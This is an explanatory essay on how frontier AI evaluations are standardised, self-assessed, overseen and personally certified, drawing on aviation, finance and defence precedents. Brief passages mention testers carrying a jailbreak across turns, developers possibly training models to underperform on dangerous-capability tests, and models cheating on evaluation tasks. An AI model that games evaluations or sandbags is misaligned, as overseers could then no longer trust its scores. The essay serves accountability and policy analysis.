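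In the United States, the natural source of common methods is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the centre evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed the proposal clause by clause and found that it depended on methods nobody had yet developed. For example, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI proposed that the centre develop these methods later, with the companies it would be evaluating. Khan also points out that the existing state laws, the EU Code and the voluntary commitments share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats.

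She thinks transparency reports would be the easiest part to standardise, because there are templates to copy. A law would still have to specify the fields, the timing, where to file the report and who rules on disputed redactions. Starting with disclosure seems right to me, because legislators can require every developer to disclose its token budget without first deciding what the budget should be.

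Government institutes can also work on methods by testing together, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. When developers each test their own models, both the model and the method vary, so an outsider cannot tell which explains a difference in scores. If two institutes run the same tasks on the same model and get different results, the difference must come from the method or chance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives testers a common procedure for elicitation, one of the most likely causes of such differences.

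OpenAI argues in its May 2026 playbook that how uniform evaluations should be depends on the claim being tested. To show that one model outperforms another, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. To measure how much a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build, even if no other model has the same one. To test safeguards, they should use a set-up that matches the attacker's. The British institute's specialists did this with GPT-5.5 by building a custom scaffold that carried one successful jailbreak from turn to turn.

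For the two invented developers, a shared scaffold would give a fair comparison of 42 with 35, but it might suit neither model, and an attacker might then get considerably better results from both. The strongest set-up is needed to check whether a model is below a safety framework's 50 per cent threshold, while a regulator that wants to rank models needs the shared one. The framework and the regulator could both require two runs, one with each set-up, but this would mean more testing.

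### The case against a single test

When every developer has to pass the same test, developers have a reason to train their models specifically for it. Just as they are tempted to raise their scores on commercial benchmarks, they are tempted to lower their scores on the known tasks in a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps by training the model to forget exactly what those tasks require. McCaslin and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to recover knowledge removed in this way. Such a narrow fix becomes easier as the test becomes more predictable.

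Tests also become less informative as models improve. o1 and o3 scored the same on the easier virology test, although o3 was better. OpenAI similarly points out that evaluations that treat a model like a chatbot, asking a question and judging the answer, miss what newer models can do over many steps with tools. A law that named a particular test could keep it in use for years after it stops being informative.

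The more serious objection is that a flaw in a shared test can affect every developer's results. Suppose any one test has a one-in-five chance of missing a dangerous ability, and three developers' models all have it. The chance that all three developers miss it is 0.8 per cent if they use different tests whose faults are unrelated, but 20 per cent if they share one test. In practice, developers borrow heavily from each other's tests, so variety helps less than this, but disagreement between tests at least gives someone a reason to look for the fault.

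SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real problems in software projects, shows how long such faults can go unnoticed. Developers across the industry reported scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that models had often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI found faulty checks that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and said that it was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

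The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, so the rest of the set probably has fewer faults. OpenAI also competes on the benchmark, but Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. If the hypothetical developer's 87 failures included faulty tasks at the same rate as OpenAI's sample, about 52 of them would have checks that reject correct answers. The model might have failed many of those tasks even with sound checks, but it needs only 12 more successes to reach the threshold.

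OpenAI's playbook treats broken problems as a standard risk. It lists wrong reference answers, missing files, unreliable tools, and software histories that contain the solution. It advises evaluators to review samples every time they run a test. A common method could require every developer to do this review, whichever tasks it used.

### Changing the tasks and keeping the method

Most of these objections are to fixed tasks. A regulator could require every developer to produce the same report and follow the same rules on elicitation, attempts and marking, while the test's owner regularly replaced the tasks. Developers would then gain less from preparing for particular questions, and a faulty batch of tasks would do damage for months rather than years.

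METR already does roughly this when it estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. It uses a shared set of tasks, one scoring method and a few standard scaffolds. When it expanded the tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up, as OpenAI's playbook describes, so readers could compare old and new models without mistaking a change in the test for a change in ability.

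The same idea can convert a threshold when the tasks change. Suppose last year's model scored 42 per cent on the old tasks and scores 36 per cent on the new ones. The new tasks are six points harder for that model, so a threshold of 50 per cent on the old tasks would correspond to about 44 per cent on the new ones. This assumes that the gap is the same for stronger models, which the owner can check by testing several older models of different ability. A developer that switched to the new tasks but kept the threshold at 50 per cent would loosen its safety framework, because a model would have to be more capable to reach the threshold.

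A common method can lead every developer to underestimate its models in the same way. This would happen if the required scaffold loses track of long tasks, or if the token budget is 10 million when scores are still rising at 100 million. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM as the science improves. A required method would need similar revisions, and the rules would need to let developers use a stronger set-up whenever it produced a higher score.

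## Self-assessment by the developer

Even with a common method, somebody has to run the test and interpret the score, and at AI companies the developer's own staff do most of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual process as having two stages. First, an internal team tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The invented developer, with 42 per cent against a threshold of 50, never reaches the second stage, so its decision not to add safeguards depends on the internal team's score.

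### From the test team to the executives

Specialists usually pass the evaluation results to executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the written procedures for this at several companies. At OpenAI, staff compile the evaluation results into one report and the planned safeguards into another. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can reverse that decision.

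Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, similar reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework. Those two made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer, and Anthropic promised a way to bring complaints about the officer to the board. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online guide to the policy's 2026 version, describes much the same order, with evaluations followed by internal feedback and then the officer's determination.

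Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the results of a developer's self-assessment. Anthropic published it on 1 September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The company ran most of the evaluations in-house, though outside testers also contributed to its decisions.

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background |
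| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" |
| Automated AI research | Risk low, and METR's outside testing was consistent with this |
| Harm from the model's own misaligned actions | Risk low, where Anthropic had previously judged it very low |
| Large-scale manipulation | Inconclusive |

Few of these conclusions follow from a score as directly as in the invented case. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a weapons programme would otherwise need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to weigh the results and decide.

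The manipulation result shows how much discretion this leaves the developer. A version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to show differences between strong models, and because the model was persuading simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but the second would apply equally to a reassuring score, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have raised it then.

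### The "own homework" argument

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how the practice has worked out in other industries. The argument has three premises:

1. The developer gains from a lenient result.
2. Outsiders cannot see the evidence.
3. Nobody inside the company has the power to resist.

If all three are true, results will lean towards release.

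In the short run, a developer fairly clearly gains from finding that its model has not crossed the threshold, since a model over it needs extra safeguards and may reach customers late. Defenders of self-assessment reply that a false finding could cost the company more in the end, through lawsuits and lost customers. But this deters a company only if it expects someone to discover the mistake and trace the harm back to it. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If a month's delay would cost $100 million in sales, that fine would be a small expense even if the state caught every violation. A lawsuit could cost far more, but the damage from a catastrophe might exceed what the company could pay.

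Self-assessment can be biased without anyone lying. Suppose the invented model had solved 76 tasks, one more than it needed to reach the threshold. The team would examine those successes closely, and if it found two in which the model had cheated, it would be right to remove them, which would lower the total to 74 and put the model below the threshold. If the model had solved 63, the team would not have the same reason to look for right answers that the grader rejected. When people check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, even honest corrections will mostly move the total toward the result they want.

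The developer's best reply is that its internal teams know its systems and development processes deeply. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point and concludes that outside assessments can complement internal ones but not replace them. This knowledge is a good reason for developers to run tests, but it doesn't show that only they should judge the results, or that outsiders couldn't learn enough if they had access.

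Anthropic (2025) gave reviewers some access for a pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It obtained reviews from METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, let both read the passages it had redacted, and published both reviews. A company will find it harder to ignore an internal reviewer's opinion that it has agreed to publish than one sent in a memo.

With such access, METR later found weaknesses in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated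 answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as negative, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because more evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. A survey with these weaknesses might have produced much the same results if the model had been dangerous.

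Access still depends heavily on the company's consent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but has not done so. Even members of Congress can struggle to get answers. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs identified three security incidents, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions about the review that the company failed to answer fully. These include which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been no other incidents.

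### Who can resist inside the company

Banks and other high-risk businesses commonly divide their internal checks on risk into what risk managers call three lines. The people who build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk officers, the second line, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, the third line, check that everyone else follows the company's rules. They report to the board, so the executives whose work they examine don't decide what the board hears.

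In the invented company, the test team and the product managers are the first line. A risk officer might ask why the team stopped at 10 million tokens when the score was still rising. Six months later, an internal auditor might check the logs to see whether the team had tested the version the company released. Internal auditors are cheaper and quicker to bring in than outside ones, and they already have security clearance to see the model. But the company employs them, and a board that wants the release may not act on what they find.

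Stelling and colleagues looked for arrangements like these in the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores run in seven steps from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria and another the rest, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

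Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the highest-scoring practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores aren't simply due to an impossible standard. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75 per cent and the median was 20. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can adopt governance practices from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risk may still need to be invented.

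| Check on the company's decisions | Companies scoring 0% | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 8 of 12 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Management risk committee | 9 of 12 | G42, 90% |
| Central team coordinating AI risk | 9 of 12 | NVIDIA, 50% |
| Internal audit | 7 of 12 | Microsoft, 50% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 10 of 12 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside assessors' findings | 12 of 12 | None |

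The median score for a dedicated risk executive was therefore 0 per cent. Even the highest scores are open to doubt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions and oversees compliance with the framework, and so is badly placed to challenge a release after approving it. Microsoft's general internal audit covers its framework, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff followed procedure. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were among the seven companies that scored 0 for internal audit.

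Companies did much better at writing down who decides. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent for their rules on whether to proceed with a model, and OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent for oversight by a board committee. OpenAI's committee has the formal power to overturn a release, so the premise that nobody inside a company can resist is too strong. More often, companies lack someone who examines the evidence independently and can take objections past the executives.

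These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so they can miss good internal auditors that a framework doesn't mention, and they don't show whether a company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. They also work or have worked for SaferAI, which contributed to G42's framework. G42 came third overall and second on governance. They disclose the connection and publish their reasons for each score. Some scores are also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

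The three premises make it likely that developers' self-assessments are biased towards release, but the evidence here doesn't establish how large the bias is. Developers sometimes report unwelcome conclusions. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour after disclosures about how its models had acted in cybersecurity evaluations. It then released the new model, so this is weak evidence of how the company would treat a finding that stood in the way of a release.

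### When European law requires an outsider

EU product law has long let manufacturers assess some goods themselves while requiring an outside body to assess others. The EU AI Act divides the AI systems it calls high-risk in the same way. These include systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, and safety components in certain regulated products.

Self-assessment under the Act is called internal control. The provider, usually the developer, checks its own quality management system against the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to review the documentation before the system goes on sale. On the other route, a notified body (an assessment organisation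 designated by a member state) must examine and approve the quality management system and the documentation.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied recognised EU standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
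| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever the existing law on that product requires, often a notified body |

According to the Act's preamble, the legislators limited outside assessment of systems such as recruitment tools, at least at first, because professional certifiers know product safety and these systems pose a different kind of risk. The European Commission can extend outside assessment later. A system that wrongly refuses people loans could hurt far more of them than a faulty lift, so the division between self-assessment and outside assessment reflects who was ready to do the checking as well as how dangerous each system is.

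*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), argued that companies should have to prove their claims, but that requiring certification of every AI system before release would be impractical. It also relayed the worry that mandatory licensing would protect large companies from new rivals. The Pentagon similarly lets some contractors with less sensitive information assess their own cybersecurity.

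Neither European route applies to general-purpose models as such, which come under the separate rules that the Code of Practice supports. But the treatment of biometrics suggests a useful principle. A biometrics provider may assess itself only if it has applied a standard that others wrote, which leaves it less room to judge in its own favour. On that principle, the invented developer would need an outside assessor, because it chose its own tasks and set its own threshold. However, as the legislators saw, there may not yet be enough outsiders who can do the work.

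### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known failure of a regulator relying on a manufacturer's staff. US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate parts of aircraft certification. Under a programme Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed employees who judged on the FAA's behalf whether its designs met the agency's rules. Delegation made sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA could not have hired enough specialists to do everything itself.

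The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The official inquiries found that during development Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6, even though it still acted on a single sensor's reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

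Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The test pilots therefore faced an easier problem than the pilots who crashed. The tests lacked construct validity, as does a cyber test that asks written questions when an attacker would have a terminal.

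According to the September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and described the outcome as catastrophic. The committee found that several of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. Boeing had strong reasons to play down differences between the MAX and the older 737, including an agreement to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the responding Boeing employees with delegated authority reported perceiving undue pressure.

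An outside regulator with full legal power can also act too slowly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix.

The United States grounded the MAX until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and cannot keep pushing the nose down after a single fault. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at a maker of large airliners, and assign them an adviser from its own staff. Managers who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. The agency must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system.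 But an expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay and their ranking for layoffs.

AI developers share many of the conditions that made delegation fail. Their staff know far more than any regulator, and the company sets their pay. A late change, such as further training, can make an earlier assessment out of date. An unfavorable result can stay inside the company unless someone has a duty to report it.

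Legal oversight is mostly weaker for AI than it was for Boeing. Boeing's employees applied rules that the FAA had written, and the agency could refuse to certify the aircraft or take back the authority it had delegated. In the United States, AI developers largely write their own thresholds, judge safety without delegated authority, and can generally release a model without a regulator's approval. Anthropic itself says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

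Aviation also has a numerical target, under which a system on a large airliner should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Crashes leave wreckage and flight recorders, and two similar ones within five months exposed the fault in MCAS. A model that helped someone make a weapon might leave no trace of its help, and the first accident could be too large to serve as a lesson.

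An AI developer's results are much easier to check than Boeing's were. Certifying an airliner again would take years, but an outside team with access to a model can repeat many of the developer's tests in days. There is therefore less excuse for relying on the developer's word.

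## Personal certification by a named official

A developer's safety statement may be more credible if a named executive has to certify it personally. Without such a rule, responsibility for a wrong statement tends to fall on no one. The test team reports a score, a committee reviews it, and lawyers edit the wording, so each can fairly say that someone else made the decision.

An executive who must sign a statement that the invented model has not crossed its threshold has a reason to ask how many times the team ran the test and why they stopped when they did. If the statement is false, investigators know whom to question first. No executive can read every log, so she will usually ask her subordinates to sign statements too, which companies call sub-certifications. The head of evaluations might certify the 63 successes, and an engineer might certify that the team tested the version going on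 sale.

With sub-certifications, everyone will want to sign for as little as possible, so a question that is nobody's specific responsibility, such as whether the 150 tasks measure the right danger, may go uncertified. Signed assurances also help an executive who would rather not know about problems, because she can later present them as proof that she had no reason for doubt.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

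The best-known rules of this kind come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Two of its sections require executives to certify a listed company's accounts.

Section 302, in the U.S. Code (2010), directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require the principal executive officer and principal financial officer to sign every annual and quarterly report. The officers certify six things, most of which have an obvious counterpart in the running case.

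| What the officers certify | A counterpart for the 150 tasks |
|---|---|
| They have reviewed the report | The executive has read the whole evaluation report |
| To their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading | The model really solved 63 tasks, and the report omits no run with a higher score |
| To their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition | The score fairly presents what the team learned about the model |
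| They are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches them, and evaluated them within the past 90 days | The executive set up a system that brings her bad results, and has recently checked that it works |
| They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them | She has told the board and any outside assessor about faulty graders, missing logs or tampering |
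| They have indicated any significant changes to the controls since that evaluation | She has disclosed later changes to the testing process |

A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, and internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its figures accurate. The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" protects an officer who makes an honest mistake. By itself, it would also protect one who avoided finding out about problems. The item on internal controls does much to prevent this by making the officers responsible for the channels through which bad news should reach them. An officer who says that nobody told her then has to explain why the system she was responsible for failed. The internal controls item is probably the part of the act most worth copying for AI.

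Section 906 calls for a separate written statement from the chief executive and the chief financial officer, to accompany every periodic report that contains financial statements. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, they must certify that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. Here the wording has no "to my knowledge" in it. The officer's state of mind matters at the next stage, when a prosecutor has to prove it:

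- An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both.
- One who does so willfully faces up to $5 million, up to 20 years, or both.

Both offences require knowledge, so carelessness is not a crime under section 906. The statute does not define "willfully", which in criminal law often means the person also knew the act was unlawful.

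An officer who signs that accounts are fairly presented can rely on extensive accounting rules that give the phrase meaning, but an AI executive has no comparable rules. Two honest executives could look at the same 63 successes and disagree about whether "below the threshold" is a fair description, so the wording of the certificate matters more for AI than for accounts.

### Certified self-assessment at the Pentagon

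The closest working model is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US defence department uses to check whether contractors protect the government information they hold. The scheme has three levels, and who does the assessment depends on the level, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification*.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Who assesses | Who affirms |
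|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | The contractor | The contractor's affirming official |
| 2, for some contracts | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | The contractor | The same |
| 2, for other contracts | Controlled unclassified information | An accredited outside assessor | The same |
| 3 | Certain controlled unclassified information that needs more protection | The department's own assessment centre | The same |

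The definition quoted in SPRS's *Affirming Official (AO) for CMMC Tutorial* describes the affirming official as a senior representative of the contractor who is responsible for the company's compliance and has the authority to affirm it. (SPRS is the department's online system for recording such results.) The official affirms every year that the company still complies. This is required even at the levels where an outsider does the assessment, so the department treats the signature as an addition to outside checking.

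Companies also need the affirmation to win contracts. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), where a contract calls for a CMMC level, officials will not award or extend it unless the company has a current passing assessment and an affirmation of continuous compliance on file. A company that doesn't sign can therefore lose business even if nobody has caught it in a lie. The later contract rule, also in the Federal Register, has subcontractors submit their own affirmations, which extends sub-certification across company boundaries.

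"Continuous" would be a demanding word for an AI developer, since any further training could put its last test out of date.

The department also had reason to want outside assessments. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently put in place the protections their contracts required. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that self-assessments began on 10 November 2025 and that outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow a year later. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended this second phase, arguing that the cost of compliance was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. It announced a 60-day review and said that in the meantime it would rely on self-assessments and selected assessments by government staff.

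MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reported in October that the department had codified the pause on 3 September. Later that month, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme. For now, the Pentagon relies almost entirely on certified self-assessment. It adopted this arrangement because outside assessment was expensive, without any finding that the self-assessments were accurate.

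In a survey of contractors by the security company Redspin, reported by MeriTalk, 78.2 per cent of respondents were working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Redspin's vice-president is a certified CMMC assessor, so the company has an interest in that result. The survey can't show whether the affirmations are true, because it covered plans and spending.

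CMMC compliance is also easier to affirm than a claim about an AI threshold. At Level 2, the official affirms that the company meets 110 requirements written by the federal standards agency. Many of these are fairly clear-cut, such as whether staff need a second form of identification to log in. The hypothetical developer wrote its own requirements, and whether it meets the most important one depends on how well a model might perform when used by people more skilled than the developer's own staff.

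### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

AI legislation came close to requiring an executive's signature in 2024. California's SB 1047, which State Sen. Scott Wiener introduced that February, included two certifications. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that it could reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. It then had to certify the basis for this conclusion under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to certify every year, also under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill, with a signature from the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

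In the invented case, the official could hardly have signed the first of these certificates honestly, because better elicitation might have closed the gap between 42 and 50 per cent.

Amendments dropped the exemption and, in August 2024, the references to perjury. The final text kept the annual signature but changed what it covered. The officer would have sent the state attorney general a statement of compliance assessing the harm the model might cause and the risk that the company's safety protocol might not be enough to prevent it. The statement would also have described how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed and the testing behind her conclusion. This certificate was better than the original because it covered something an officer could know and let readers see how thoroughly she had checked. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September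 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

Later laws still provide for a responsible executive but no longer require the executive's signature. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the auditors must assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The firm compares the Illinois act with the laws in California and New York, and mentions no signing requirement for senior personnel in any of the three.

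The federal bill goes further, but it puts the signatures elsewhere. As introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the lead auditor to sign and certify the results of each annual compliance audit, in almost the same words that SB 1047 used for its auditors. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, the IVO's lead assessment partner or an equivalent official would sign a report and certify that:

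1. the report is accurate and omits no material information;
2. the IVO was qualified to do the assessment;
3. the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as federal rules define them;
4. the assessment followed those rules.

The developer would have 14 days to describe the steps it was taking in response to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough. The IVO would remain responsible for any work done by its subcontractors.

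Neither the state laws nor the U.S. House of Representatives bill as introduced appears to require an executive of the developer to certify its safety claims. The bill's closest provision is a registration form that names a primary contact, who is responsible for receiving inquiries. The bill also forbids developers to make knowingly false statements in their transparency reports, but that duty falls on the company. The EU AI Act does require a named person to sign the declaration of conformity for a high-risk system, but this declaration doesn't cover general-purpose models as such, and the responsibility it creates falls on the provider.

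This division of work is odd because the person signing the IVO's certificate must attest to the first item without the qualifier "to my knowledge," even though she depends on what the developer chooses to show her, while the executive who controls the evidence signs nothing. Without waiting for Congress, an AI auditor could refuse to give an opinion until the developer's management signs a letter stating that it has handed over all the relevant records. Management already signs such a letter in financial audits.

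### Whether signing changes conduct

Nobody has yet measured how a signature affects AI evaluations, so the evidence comes from company accounts and psychology. It is weaker than the popularity of personal certification would suggest.

On 27 June 2002, two days after WorldCom disclosed its fraud, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found essentially no reaction in share prices when companies filed these oaths or missed the deadline. Prices should have moved if investors had thought that the oaths revealed something new. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that the shares of large banks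 did rise. Outsiders find it unusually hard to judge the value of a bank's loans, so an oath from a bank may be more informative. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to judge, but Hirtle's sample was small. Neither study could show whether executives had checked their accounts more carefully before they swore.

Work on conduct after the act is more encouraging. In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006), Lobo and Zhou found that companies became more cautious once their executives had to certify. They made less use of accounting choices that raise reported profit, and they recognised losses sooner. But it is hard to say how much of this caution came from certification, because around the same time Congress created a new regulator for auditors, Enron's auditor collapsed, and executives were reading about arrests in the newspapers.

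Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after 2002 companies manipulated earnings less through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target. The resulting accounts could still be accurate. Similarly, an AI executive who has to sign for an evaluation score will take care that it is right, but she might approve a smaller token budget for the evaluation so that the score comes out lower.

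Prosecutors have brought few criminal cases for false certification under the act. Richard Scrushy, the founder and former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial on that charge. Prosecutors put the fraud at about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former HealthSouth employees pleaded guilty, and all five of the company's former chief financial officers testified against Scrushy. He argued that his subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from him. On 28 June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

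Four years later, a judge in a civil case brought on behalf of shareholders found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The two results are compatible because a civil case requires less proof. But the prosecution had lost the criminal case even though five finance chiefs testified about what he knew, which shows a weakness in any certificate that depends on the signer's knowledge, because that knowledge can be hard to prove.

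Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since, probably in part because they rarely need it. Securities fraud carries up to 25 years under the U.S. Code, longer than the maximum for a willfully false certificate, and the same evidence that an executive knew the accounts were false would support either charge. Prosecutions may also be few because the threat deters executives from signing false certificates, but the low count alone isn't enough to tell whether that is the reason or prosecutors are neglecting the law.

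Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people gave more honest answers when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment in which car-insurance customers reported their mileage. Some government agencies changed their forms in response. In 2020 the same researchers and two others published *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, which reported no effect in five experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, or in a close repeat of one original experiment, with 1,235. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

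This episode doesn't prove that signatures do nothing, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The experiments compared two places to sign, so they couldn't show what happens when nobody signs, and their participants didn't face prison. But the episode did end the hope that a signature makes people honest by reminding them of their morals. If certification works, it has to work through the questions executives ask before they sign and the consequences they expect afterwards.

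### A statement the officer could sign

An executive at the invented developer can't truthfully certify that its model is unable to solve half of all such tasks. She can certify what the team did, what it found, and what she did to make sure. Suppose the team gave each attempt 10 million tokens and the score was still rising at that limit. Her statement might then read:

> 1. I have read the full evaluation report and questioned the people who ran the tests and graded the answers.
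> 2. Our team tested the version we intend to release, with its safeguards off, on the 150 tasks in our safety framework. The model solved 63. The framework requires extra safeguards at 75.
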